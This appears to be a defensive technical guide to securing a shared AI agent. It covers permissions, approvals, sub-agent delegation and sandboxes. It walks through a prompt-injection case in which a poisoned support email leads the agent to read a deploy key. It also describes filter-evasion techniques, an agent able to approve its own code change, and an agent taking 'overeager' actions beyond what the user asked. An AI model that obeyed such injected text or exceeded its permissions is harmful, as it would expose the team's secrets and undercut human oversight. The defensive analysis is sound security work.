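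The service then checks whether that role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether the workspace has exceeded its limit on calls. The argument rules cover file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of files to be written. The default policy gives non-owners no shell, file or email tools and permits no web addresses.

To use such a service, the team would need software that signs messages with this kind of key, which ordinary chat apps do not do. The service also controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their own shell, file and web tools left on, the model carried out the sensitive action through those tools and never contacted the service. The operator therefore has to disable the built-in tools or confine the agent so that those tools cannot reach anything valuable.

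Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos* and tried each on 15 models. Each model faced each attack five times, at different randomness settings, and failed if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. The 14 models that completed all eight tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool.

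That perfect score is less informative than it looks, because the test labelled every caller a non-owner and the policy denied non-owners the tools that the attacks required. Kodathala acknowledges that the result follows directly from the rule, and emphasises that it was the same for every model. The reported delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision is too short to include a network request to another machine.

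In a more useful comparison of policy designs on nine cases, the full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but did not identify the sender blocked four. In the other five, the attacker wanted to use an ordinary tool such as the shell. A policy that cannot tell people apart must either let the impostor use the shell or deny it to the owner as well. Kodathala is the sole author of the system and its evaluation, and he reimplemented the competing designs instead of running their code, but the argument for identifying the sender does not depend on those numbers.

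### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem in Hardy's 1988 paper also arises in ordinary software. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its users cannot access. If a user names the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrites it, because the operating system checks the compiler's rights and not the user's.

The paper's subtitle, "why capabilities might have been invented", points to a remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If users had been required to supply a capability for the output file, this user could not have supplied one for the billing file, and the request would have failed.

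An assistant that releases code for the contractor is the same kind of confused deputy. Sender-specific permissions fix this by checking the contractor's rights as well as the assistant's. Prompt injection is harder to fix because the person making the request may be allowed to do what the attacker wants.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes injection as untrusted content gaining a human user's authority. It recommends keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The support mailbox belongs in both, because the administrator authorises the agent to read it and strangers write its contents. Deciding on a tool call requires both records, but a check on the sender uses only the record of authority.

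### When the administrator opens the email

Suppose the team has correctly configured its permissions so that the administrator has a shell and the contractor doesn't. The administrator asks the assistant to summarise the overnight mail. The gateway recognises the administrator's account, links it to the turn and makes the shell available. The agent opens the poisoned email, and the model proposes a command that reads the deploy key. The software confirms that the administrator may run shell commands and runs the proposed one.

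Every check worked as designed. If the contractor had asked for the same summary, the agent would have had no shell access for that turn and the command would have failed. Under sender-specific permissions, a poisoned email is therefore most dangerous when the person with the most permissions asks the agent about it.

OpenClaw's documentation warns that its per-sender controls do not authenticate quoted messages, attachments, web pages or tool results, so another person's text can influence a turn that the owner started. Kodathala likewise says that binding a turn to a user does not constrain an injection that runs under that user's own authority. A signature does not show that the customer's "steps to reproduce the bug" are safe to follow, only that the developer sent them.

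Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in an agent's tasks. In the banking tasks, aiAuthZ blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. The signatures didn't help, because the injection and the user had the same identity. Rules on arguments, chiefly a list of known payees, blocked the calls. That list also stopped a legitimate first payment to someone new, and when there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Neither model had let an attack succeed without aiAuthZ, so on this test the service reduced task completion with no measured gain in security.

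The untrusted text can also come from inside the company. In OpenClaw's group chats, a message that does not mention the agent normally does not start a turn, but the gateway can keep it as context for a later one. The contractor's remark may therefore be in the context when the administrator next addresses the assistant. The default keeps all quoted messages and thread history, but an operator can restrict them to permitted senders. This restriction would not exclude the contractor, who is a permitted sender, or the email, which arrives through a tool.

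Direct messages can mix in the same way. According to OpenClaw's newer documentation, the local setup routine no longer separates them by sender. Unless the operator does so, the contractor's private message may be in the conversation history when the agent responds to the administrator.

### Permissions that depend on what the agent has read

A cautious rule would take account of everyone whose text is in the context. Let P(x) be the set of actions that person x may cause. For a turn whose context contains text by authors a₁ to aₙ, the agent would have only the permissions that all of them share:

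P(turn) = P(a₁) ∩ P(a₂) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ)

Sender-specific permission uses only the sender's permissions, P(sender). Under the cautious rule, the assistant starts with the administrator's permissions and loses them when it opens the customer's email, because a customer may not cause any action on the team's systems. It can still write the summary. The poisoned instruction fails because the assistant has already lost shell access when the model reads it.

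Dropping permissions this way is simple, and software can enforce it without understanding the email. It also makes the assistant less useful, because the administrator cannot ask it to fix the reported bug in the same conversation. The restriction has to apply whenever text from the email is in the agent's context. If the agent saves part of the email to memory, any later turn that retrieves it needs the same restriction. If an operator restores the shell after each reply but keeps the transcript, malicious instructions in the email can still lead the agent to misuse the shell on a later turn.

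Tracking where data came from lets an agent continue more of its work. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes two systems that do this. CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request and confines the agent to it, so untrusted data can fill in values but cannot add steps. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and fixed rules outside the model determine where the data may go. With either system, the agent could search the billing system for an invoice number from the email but could not send a secret to an address from the same email.

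The operator can also split the work between agents, so that the one that reads mail never has shell access. The table compares how the three remedies handle requests the administrator might make.

| Administrator's request | Drop permissions after reading | Track where data came from | Separate reading from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this email" | Works, and the injected command finds no shell | Works, and the injected command is not in the plan | Works, and the reader has no shell |
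| "Look up the invoice it mentions" | Fails unless the lookup tool remains available | Works, with the number treated as untrusted data | Works if the reader passes on only the number |
| "Do what the customer asks" | Fails if the task needs a removed tool | Offers little help, because the plan itself must come from the email | The acting agent receives the customer's instructions |

None of the remedies can safely automate the last request, because the administrator has asked the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. That request needs a narrow list of actions that customers may trigger, or a person who approves each one. Data tracking also depends on correct labels. If the developer pastes the customer's text into a chat message, the software will label it as the developer's unless someone marks it otherwise. Dantuluri and Sundi note that even when a system removes injected instructions,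 an attacker can still lead the model to a wrong conclusion by giving it false but ordinary-looking data.

For the team's mailbox, dropping permissions is the better starting point. The assistant needs few tools to summarize mail and draft replies, and the operator can check that it no longer has shell access. Data tracking is worth its complexity when the assistant must regularly use details from customers' mail in other systems.

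### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, often called a sub-agent. If the main agent passes on its full credential, the sub-agent can do everything that the main agent can, even if its task is only to read one mailbox. Authority should narrow at each handover. If A₀ is what the person granted and Aₖ is what the agent holds after k handovers, then:

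A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ

Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common agent frameworks enforce this. Their standard requires that an agent cannot exceed the authority it received, even if an attacker completely controls the model's output. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three confined a hijacked agent or narrowed the authority it passed on. The frameworks don't claim to be authorisation systems, so the developer has to enforce these limits.

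The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better. Its authorisation specification of July 2026 ties each access token to one server, so a token for one service doesn't work on another. But it has no way to narrow a token's permissions at each handover between agents. Deployed servers can also fall well short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without authentication.

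Their own remedy is a broker, a service between the agents and the tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, expires soon and works only for the program that receives it. An agent can add restrictions to the authority it passes on but cannot remove any. The broker checks every tool call against the token without involving the model. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

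In a simulation of 2,000 delegations, the environment offered 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with the full credential could perform all of them, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. The size of that difference depends on how large the researchers made the environment. More importantly, with a narrowed token, the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and would not grow if the company added more tools.

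The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a separate test. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the identity of the program that owned it, so binding tokens to programs helps only if an attacker cannot impersonate those programs.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They tested the broker without a live model, so the results confirm that the rules limit authority but do not show whether agents can finish real work within such narrow limits. If the main agent's model chooses the limits after reading the poisoned email, it can request a token carrying all of the agent's own authority, and the request would pass the broker's checks. Basing the limits on a fixed rule or the person's original request is safer.

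OpenClaw removes some tools from every sub-agent and lets operators remove more. The team could use this to give a sub-agent access only to the support mailbox. The poisoned email could then make the sub-agent misread or misreport the mail, but the sub-agent could not read the deploy key. Its summary may still carry the attacker's instruction back to the main agent, which can release code.

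## When does human approval of a command protect anything?

The team could require a person to approve any code before the main agent releases it. An approval is a decision, by a person or a classifier, to let one proposed action proceed. It protects the team only if the command that runs is the one the approver saw, and if the approver is paying attention and can recognise a harmful command.

### What an approval must bind

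When the administrator approves a request, software has to tie that approval to one action. It records the details of the request and compares them with the command immediately before running it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (May 2026) and its advanced page (November) describe the checks in the last column of this table.

| Detail | What could go wrong without it | OpenClaw's check |
|---|---|---|
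| Command and arguments | The agent deletes a different folder from the one it named | Both must match exactly |
| Working directory | The same file name points to another project's file | Must match exactly |
| Inherited settings and programs | A different program with the same name runs | Compares the settings, each program's real location and the contents of writable programs |
| Files the command uses | Someone edits a script after the approval | Compares one local script, if it can identify one |
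| Requester | Another conversation uses the approval | Agent and session must match |
| Approver | Anyone in the chat can say yes | Accepts decisions only from authorised accounts |
| Time limit | The answer comes after circumstances have changed | Unanswered requests expire after 30 minutes |

OpenClaw's requester check isn't enough on a shared agent, because a group chat's session can contain several people. The team would also need the gateway's record of which account started the turn.

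An approval should work only once, or the agent could repeat an approved payment. OpenClaw gives each request an ID, and a one-time approval covers only the command in that request. Lecture slides from UT Austin also recommend storing a hash of the state that the approver saw, so that software can check whether the state has changed before acting. They warn against treating an operator's absence as permission. When OpenClaw can't reach an approver, it blocks the command, follows an allowlist or runs the command anyway, depending on the operator's settings. The May 2026 documentation gives blocking as the default in one passage but lists running the command among the default host settings, so an operator who turns prompts on should set this behavior explicitly.

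### When the approved command loads another file

Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 count.py`, a script that counts open support tickets and imports its output heading from `labels.py`. The administrator reads `count.py` and approves the command. Before it runs, a colleague changes the heading in `labels.py` from "Open tickets" to "All tickets". The command, the directory and `count.py` are unchanged, but the output is now mislabeled. Python executes any code in `labels.py` when it imports the file, so the colleague's edit could have done much more than change a heading.

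OpenClaw binds at most one local file, so it would not detect the edit. If it cannot identify exactly one file, as with many package scripts that start other programs, it refuses to run the command based on an approval. A hash of the whole project would detect the change to `labels.py`, but not changes to packages installed elsewhere or code that the script downloads. A sandbox limits the damage from all of these.

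An approver can misjudge a command even when nobody changes a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. Of the 290 reports the study analysed, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects on files.

### Guardrails for operator intent

OpenClaw's maintainers call command approvals "guardrails for operator intent, not hostile multi-tenant isolation". Approvals help operators catch commands they did not mean to run, but the maintainers do not offer them as protection for one user of a gateway against another.

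Command approvals offer limited protection because the file checks are incomplete and an authorised operator can switch approvals off for a session. They also cover only shell commands, so they would not stop an agent from reading another user's transcript through the session tools. An approval can still prevent an honest mistake, such as a deletion in the wrong folder, but only if the operator has changed the default setting, which asks nobody for approval.

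### Who may approve

If the contractor asks for a release, the assistant posts an approval request in the group chat, and the contractor can approve it themselves, the approval adds only a delay. Self-approval is also weak when the requester is honest but deceived. A developer who has pasted in a customer's "steps to reproduce the bug" believes the steps are safe and will probably approve the resulting commands. With a second approver, the attacker has to deceive two people.

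On Discord and Telegram, OpenClaw may show an approval request to everyone in a chat, but only accounts on a list of approvers can answer it, and the requester need not be on that list. In Microsoft Teams and similar chats, anyone authorised to give the agent commands in a chat can by default approve requests that started there, including their own. OpenClaw's documentation advises operators to treat the right to decide approvals as equivalent to the right to run commands remotely.

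Software has to check approval rights on every route to a decision. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a chat command that let clients without those rights approve or deny requests. The flaw affected OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2.

Business software often enforces a separation of duties, in which one person requests an action and another approves it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* states that users of the payment service cannot approve their own requests, which expire after 14 days. Stripe applies default approval rules when an agent's key creates a refund, cancels a subscription or starts an outgoing payment. Okta, which sells access-management software, also blocks self-approval when it draws the reviewer from a group. In the example team, the administrator and the developer could approve each other's releases, while the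 contractor could request a release but approve none. The administrator and the developer would then both have to be available, so the team should reserve this rule for a few serious actions.

The approver needs to see the details the approval covers, who requested the command, and whether the agent had read outside text beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, because an injected instruction can make the agent write a persuasive one.

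The approver must also understand the command. Anthropic believes most Claude Code users can read shell commands, but does not expect the office workers who use its Cowork product to do so. It therefore gave Cowork a fixed boundary that does not depend on the user's judgement.

### Approval rates and attention

Anthropic's telemetry showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. These rates don't measure how often users mistakenly approve dangerous commands. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and refuse 700. The approval rate is 93% whether they refuse all ten dangerous commands or approve all ten. If an agent proposes mostly routine commands, an attentive user should approve nearly all of them.

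To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It would have allowed only six of the commands that testers refused, so adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

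Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had a stake in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default.

People did better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. This result is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the session was short and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some of the seven were also fairly harmless, such as an unrequested call to confirm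 a flight, which most participants allowed.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that covered seven kinds of agent action. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among all respondents, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files this way, and 36% often did so for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Stealing the deploy key requires both kinds of access.

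Of the developers who knew of at least one security incident or bad practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjustment for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers. Respondents who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve access to secrets and destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

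Users may also pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for single commands or calls, while a few request it for a whole plan. A plan is easier to judge, but approving it does not restrict the commands the agent runs to carry it out.

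### Automated approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most permission prompts. File reads and edits inside the project run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so it would never read the poisoned email. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about those. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

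On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed about 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Suppose the team's assistant proposes 10,000 benign commands and 10 risky ones, and the same rates apply:

- benign commands blocked: 10,000 × 0.004 = 40
- risky commands blocked: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
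- risky commands that run: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2

Only about one in six blocked commands would be risky. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one risky command runs is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of the ten risky commands on average, but it would block 850 benign ones.

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also measured it only on actions that Claude took on its own initiative, not on any caused by prompt injection, so it does not predict how often the classifier would miss a command from the poisoned email. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the repository's history.

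Miss rates in later tests varied widely with the actions used. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples before and after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of an independent stress test whose tasks deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Though second-hand, the summary shows how poorly the classifier can perform when the user's instructions are ambiguous.

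| Reviewer | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, original tests | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, original tests | 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Paid testers, August 2026 | The same 1,053 commands | 86% | Anthropic |
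| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 12% before strengthening, 7% after | Anthropic |
| Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | BestHub |

Anthropic has since commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injection attacks. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using software versions from July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the safeguards, 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720 runs, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative about automated review, which cut the attackers' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

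By August 2026, Anthropic had also designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for it, as the employee unknowingly did in its February exercise. That month, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

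### Approving once and running many times

A standing approval is another way to reduce prompts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises against it for actions that would cross a sandbox's limits, such as opening a new network connection. NVIDIA's red team recommends that a person approve each instance, because "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control".

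If the developer permanently allows the assistant to run a test script, the contractor's later edits to that script will run without a prompt. A standing approval for Python covers any Python program. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any program in a given language. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules.

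NVIDIA itself warns that frequent approval prompts teach people to approve without reading, and the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with that. Rules written in advance may not help much either. When Yan let participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about.

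The better solution is to ask for approval rarely. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 prompts would see 16. If those 16 still included every dangerous request, the share of prompts that deserved refusal would be about six times higher. The 84% figure does not measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

NVIDIA's scheme follows the same logic. The agent can work freely inside its project folder, except on configuration files, and can perform a few listed operations outside it. Anything else requires approval each time, and certain critical files stay off limits even with approval. A standing approval is reasonable for a command whose effect is narrow and cannot change. For example, OpenClaw can let simple text filters such as `head` and `wc` run without approval, but only on text passed directly to them, not on files.

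Under such a scheme, the team's assistant could summarise mail and run tests in a sandbox without asking anyone. Each release would need a second person's approval, and the sandbox would block any attempt to read the deploy key, even if someone had approved it.

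## How does a sandbox confine a shell, and how strong are the different kinds?

A sandbox can stop an approved command from reading the deploy key because a program can open a file only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network and every running process. Some sandboxes add rules about which system calls a process can make and which files it can access, while others give the process a different kernel to call.

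### From a line of text to a system call

Suppose the team's assistant runs `python3 count.py`, the script that counts open support tickets. The runtime passes the line to a shell, the shell starts a new process, and the process loads Python. When Python asks to open the ticket file, Linux handles the call in this order:

1. If the process has a seccomp filter, the filter allows or refuses the call according to its type.
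2. The kernel looks for the file in the process's mount namespace, its private view of the machine's folders. The process cannot name a file outside this view.
3. The kernel compares the process's user account with the file's permissions.
4. If the process has Landlock rules, which list the folders it may read or change, the kernel checks the file against them.

The operator can protect the deploy key by leaving it out of the namespace, giving it to another user account, or omitting its folder from the Landlock rules. Any of these makes the read fail, no matter who approved the command.

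Child processes inherit all these limits. If `count.py` imports another file or starts a second shell, the resulting system calls go through the same checks. A filter on command text can check only the words `python3 count.py`. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) lists nested shells, encoded text and run-time imports among the techniques that defeat such filters. NVIDIA's red team says that an application can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what the resulting process does.

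A Linux process can tighten its own seccomp and Landlock limits but never loosen them, so an injected command can't lift them. A runtime that needs different limits for the next request has to start a new process.

The operating system enforces these limits only on processes inside the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined checked file access and processed input at the same privilege level. An attacker who took control of the input-handling code could therefore also interfere with the check.

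*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested 74 attacks on a coding agent, all of which succeeded when the agent had no defences. An allowlist of commands stopped 8, and a sandbox around the commands stopped 18. The sandbox also caught programs that wrote outside the project folder or opened network connections, but attacks on the approval process still succeeded. The paper's own, broader design includes a sandbox around the agent process. When the researchers removed that sandbox, the agent could edit the approval records and approve its own change to the code. Many of the 74 attacks target things that a sandbox around commands is not meant to protect, so 18 out of 74 does not represent that sandbox's success rate against ordinary attacks.

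### Limits that share the host's kernel

The simplest way to confine the assistant is to run it under a separate user account. If the key belongs to another account and its permissions exclude everyone else, the assistant can't read it. However, coding agents usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them. Even under a separate account, the assistant shares the host's network and can read any file that all accounts may read.

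A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the folder tree, the process list or the network. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one that uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only, open chosen folders for writing and cut off the network. This protects files from changes but leaves them readable, so the deploy key would be visible unless the operator excluded it.

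Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make, which closes off parts of the kernel that might contain flaws. It can't control which files a process opens, because the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 361 system calls that Docker, the most common container software, allows by default.

Landlock restricts access to individual files and folders, and a program can apply it to itself without administrator rights. From Linux 6.7, it can also restrict outgoing TCP connections, which web traffic normally uses. That version checks only the port number, which is usually the same for a trusted website and an attacker's, and it does not filter UDP, another common protocol. Restricting which servers a program can reach requires a separate filter or proxy.

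On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of allowed and forbidden operations to a process and everything it starts. The Mac's own kernel enforces the profile, so a flaw in that kernel or an overly permissive profile could let a command escape the sandbox.

A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time with a packaged set of files. Programs inside it seem to have a machine to themselves, but they still call the host's kernel. A single flaw in that kernel can let a program escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns. Operators can also weaken a container by sharing sensitive host folders with it or starting it in privileged mode, which removes many of its restrictions.

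### Adding a second kernel

Google's gVisor places a second kernel, called the Sentry, between a container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and reimplements much of Linux's handling of them. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) explains that the Sentry also runs in its own namespace and must rely on another process, the Gofer, to handle files. An attacker who found a flaw in the Sentry would still face these restrictions and would usually need a second flaw to reach the host.

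Files from the host may still occupy memory shared with other workloads. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines information leaks through the host's file cache and notes that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of these files.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host runs the machine with help from the processor and provides virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. The assistant's command calls the guest kernel, so to reach the host, an attacker usually has to take over that kernel and then find a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device. The guest still shares the physical hardware with the host, as well as any host folders the operator has connected.

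A microVM is a virtual machine reduced to a small Linux system with few virtual devices. Amazon uses one called Firecracker for its Lambda service, which runs customers' code. Kata Containers puts containers in lightweight virtual machines and works with the usual container tools. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, which some tasks need, but its additional devices give an attacker more code to search for flaws.

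Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products at their default settings on one Linux server in May 2026. They counted the distinct system calls each product made to the host during the same Python workload, and ran 28 probes for host information such as the processor model or disk serial numbers.

| Product | Type | Different host system calls | Probes that revealed host information |
|---|---|---|---|
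| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 |
| gVisor | Second kernel as a program | 41 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 |

Using fewer kinds of system call exposes less of the host's kernel, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws the exposed part contains. The host-side filters follow a similar pattern. They allow E2B's Firecracker process 55 different system calls and gVisor's Sentry 84, whereas Daytona applied no seccomp filter because it starts its containers in privileged mode. A carefully configured container would therefore have a stronger boundary than Daytona's, although it would still share the host's kernel.

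The same study counted how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks a program could reach in each sandbox. The count was lowest in gVisor, at 5, and highest in Arrakis, at 12. However, a call from inside a microVM normally goes to the guest kernel, so reaching a feature there does not give an attacker the same access as reaching it in the host kernel. The researchers reasonably decline to combine their measurements into one ranking.

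The comparison also leaves out Seatbelt. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, treats containers as weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs, because the ranking depends on which attacks one expects.

### The cost of isolation

Wang and Zheng (2026) give typical start-up times for several of these mechanisms in *Sandlock*. They benchmarked Docker and their own tool, which uses Landlock and seccomp, but estimated the others, so the first two figures are more reliable. *Caging the Agents* (2026) adds figures for agents running under gVisor.

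| Mechanism | Still shared with the host | What an attacker must defeat | Start-up and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, network, generally readable files | File permissions, a privileged program or the kernel | Negligible |
| Seccomp and Landlock | Kernel and permitted files | A gap in the rules or the kernel | About 5 ms to start |
| Bubblewrap with namespaces | Kernel and connected folders | A gap in the setup or the kernel | About 30 ms to start |
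| Seatbelt | Kernel and whatever the profile allows | A gap in the profile or the kernel | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Docker container | Kernel and connected folders | A configuration error or the kernel | About 300 ms to start |
| gVisor | Connected files and a restricted part of the kernel | The Sentry, then its restrictions or the host kernel | About 200 ms to start, file reads 20 to 40% slower |
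| MicroVM | Hypervisor, hardware and connected folders | Usually the guest kernel, then the hypervisor or a device | About 100 ms to start |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware and connected folders | As for a microVM, with more devices to attack | Usually the slowest to start |

Start-up times depend heavily on the setup. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the system DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that microVMs start more slowly and use more memory than containers. Wang and Zheng found the opposite order for start-up. DeepSeek mainly uses microVMs and containers, and keeps full virtual machines for tasks that depend on a particular operating system.

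*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that start-up times for hosted sandboxes, containers and cloud virtual machines differed by a factor of more than 100. For the heaviest workload, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, because most of the time went to the work itself.

Total start-up time also depends on how often the operator starts a new sandbox. If the assistant runs 50 commands and puts each in a new Docker container, start-up adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 seconds. Using a new bubblewrap sandbox for each command adds 1.5 seconds, and using one container for the whole session adds 0.3 seconds. Preparing the container and the agent can take longer than these start-up times. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that this preparation took 31 to 48% of the total time.

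Once running, a container can be almost as fast as the bare machine. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites an early comparison that found a noticeable slowdown only in disk-heavy work. But Wang and Zheng found that the Redis database reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

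The inconvenience of sandboxing may discourage people from using it more than the delay does. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited informally through his own networks, so this is only a rough indication. Respondents complained about the setup work and moving files in and out. Some agents include no operating-system isolation. *Harness Engineering* reports that the agent Hermes leaves isolation to the execution environment the operator chooses, while OpenCode relies on rules about commands.

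Customers can send text to the team's assistant, so a second kernel is worth the modest delay. The assistant runs on a server, where the administrator can set up gVisor or a microVM once for everyone. NVIDIA's red team also recommends a separate kernel, though it treats network controls and limits on file writes as mandatory first steps. The administrator would still need to keep the deploy key out of the folders shared with the sandbox.

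### Anthropic's three deployments

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Each session has its own temporary files, and the code can't reach the user's computer. The user doesn't have to judge any commands. This boundary is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first it asked for approval before any write, shell command or network connection. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, and Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As the company described it in May 2026, the sandbox allows reads, limits writes to the project folder and blocks the network by default. A hijacked command could therefore read a deploy key on the same machine,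 but it couldn't send the key out directly.

By design, some commands can also run outside this sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. According to *Harness Engineering*, users also have to turn the sandbox on.

Cowork, Anthropic's product for office workers, originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose which folder to connect, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. No process had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out because Cowork could not respond at all when the virtual machine failed to start, but commands still ran inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring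 activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

Anthropic chose between these two designs based on how well it expects each product's users to judge shell commands. This justifies giving office workers stronger isolation, but it is a weak reason to give developers less, since most of the paid testers in its coding study let a clearly dangerous command through. With a shared assistant, the people at risk may not even see the approval prompt. For example, a customer whose mail the assistant can read has no say in whether the developer approves a command.

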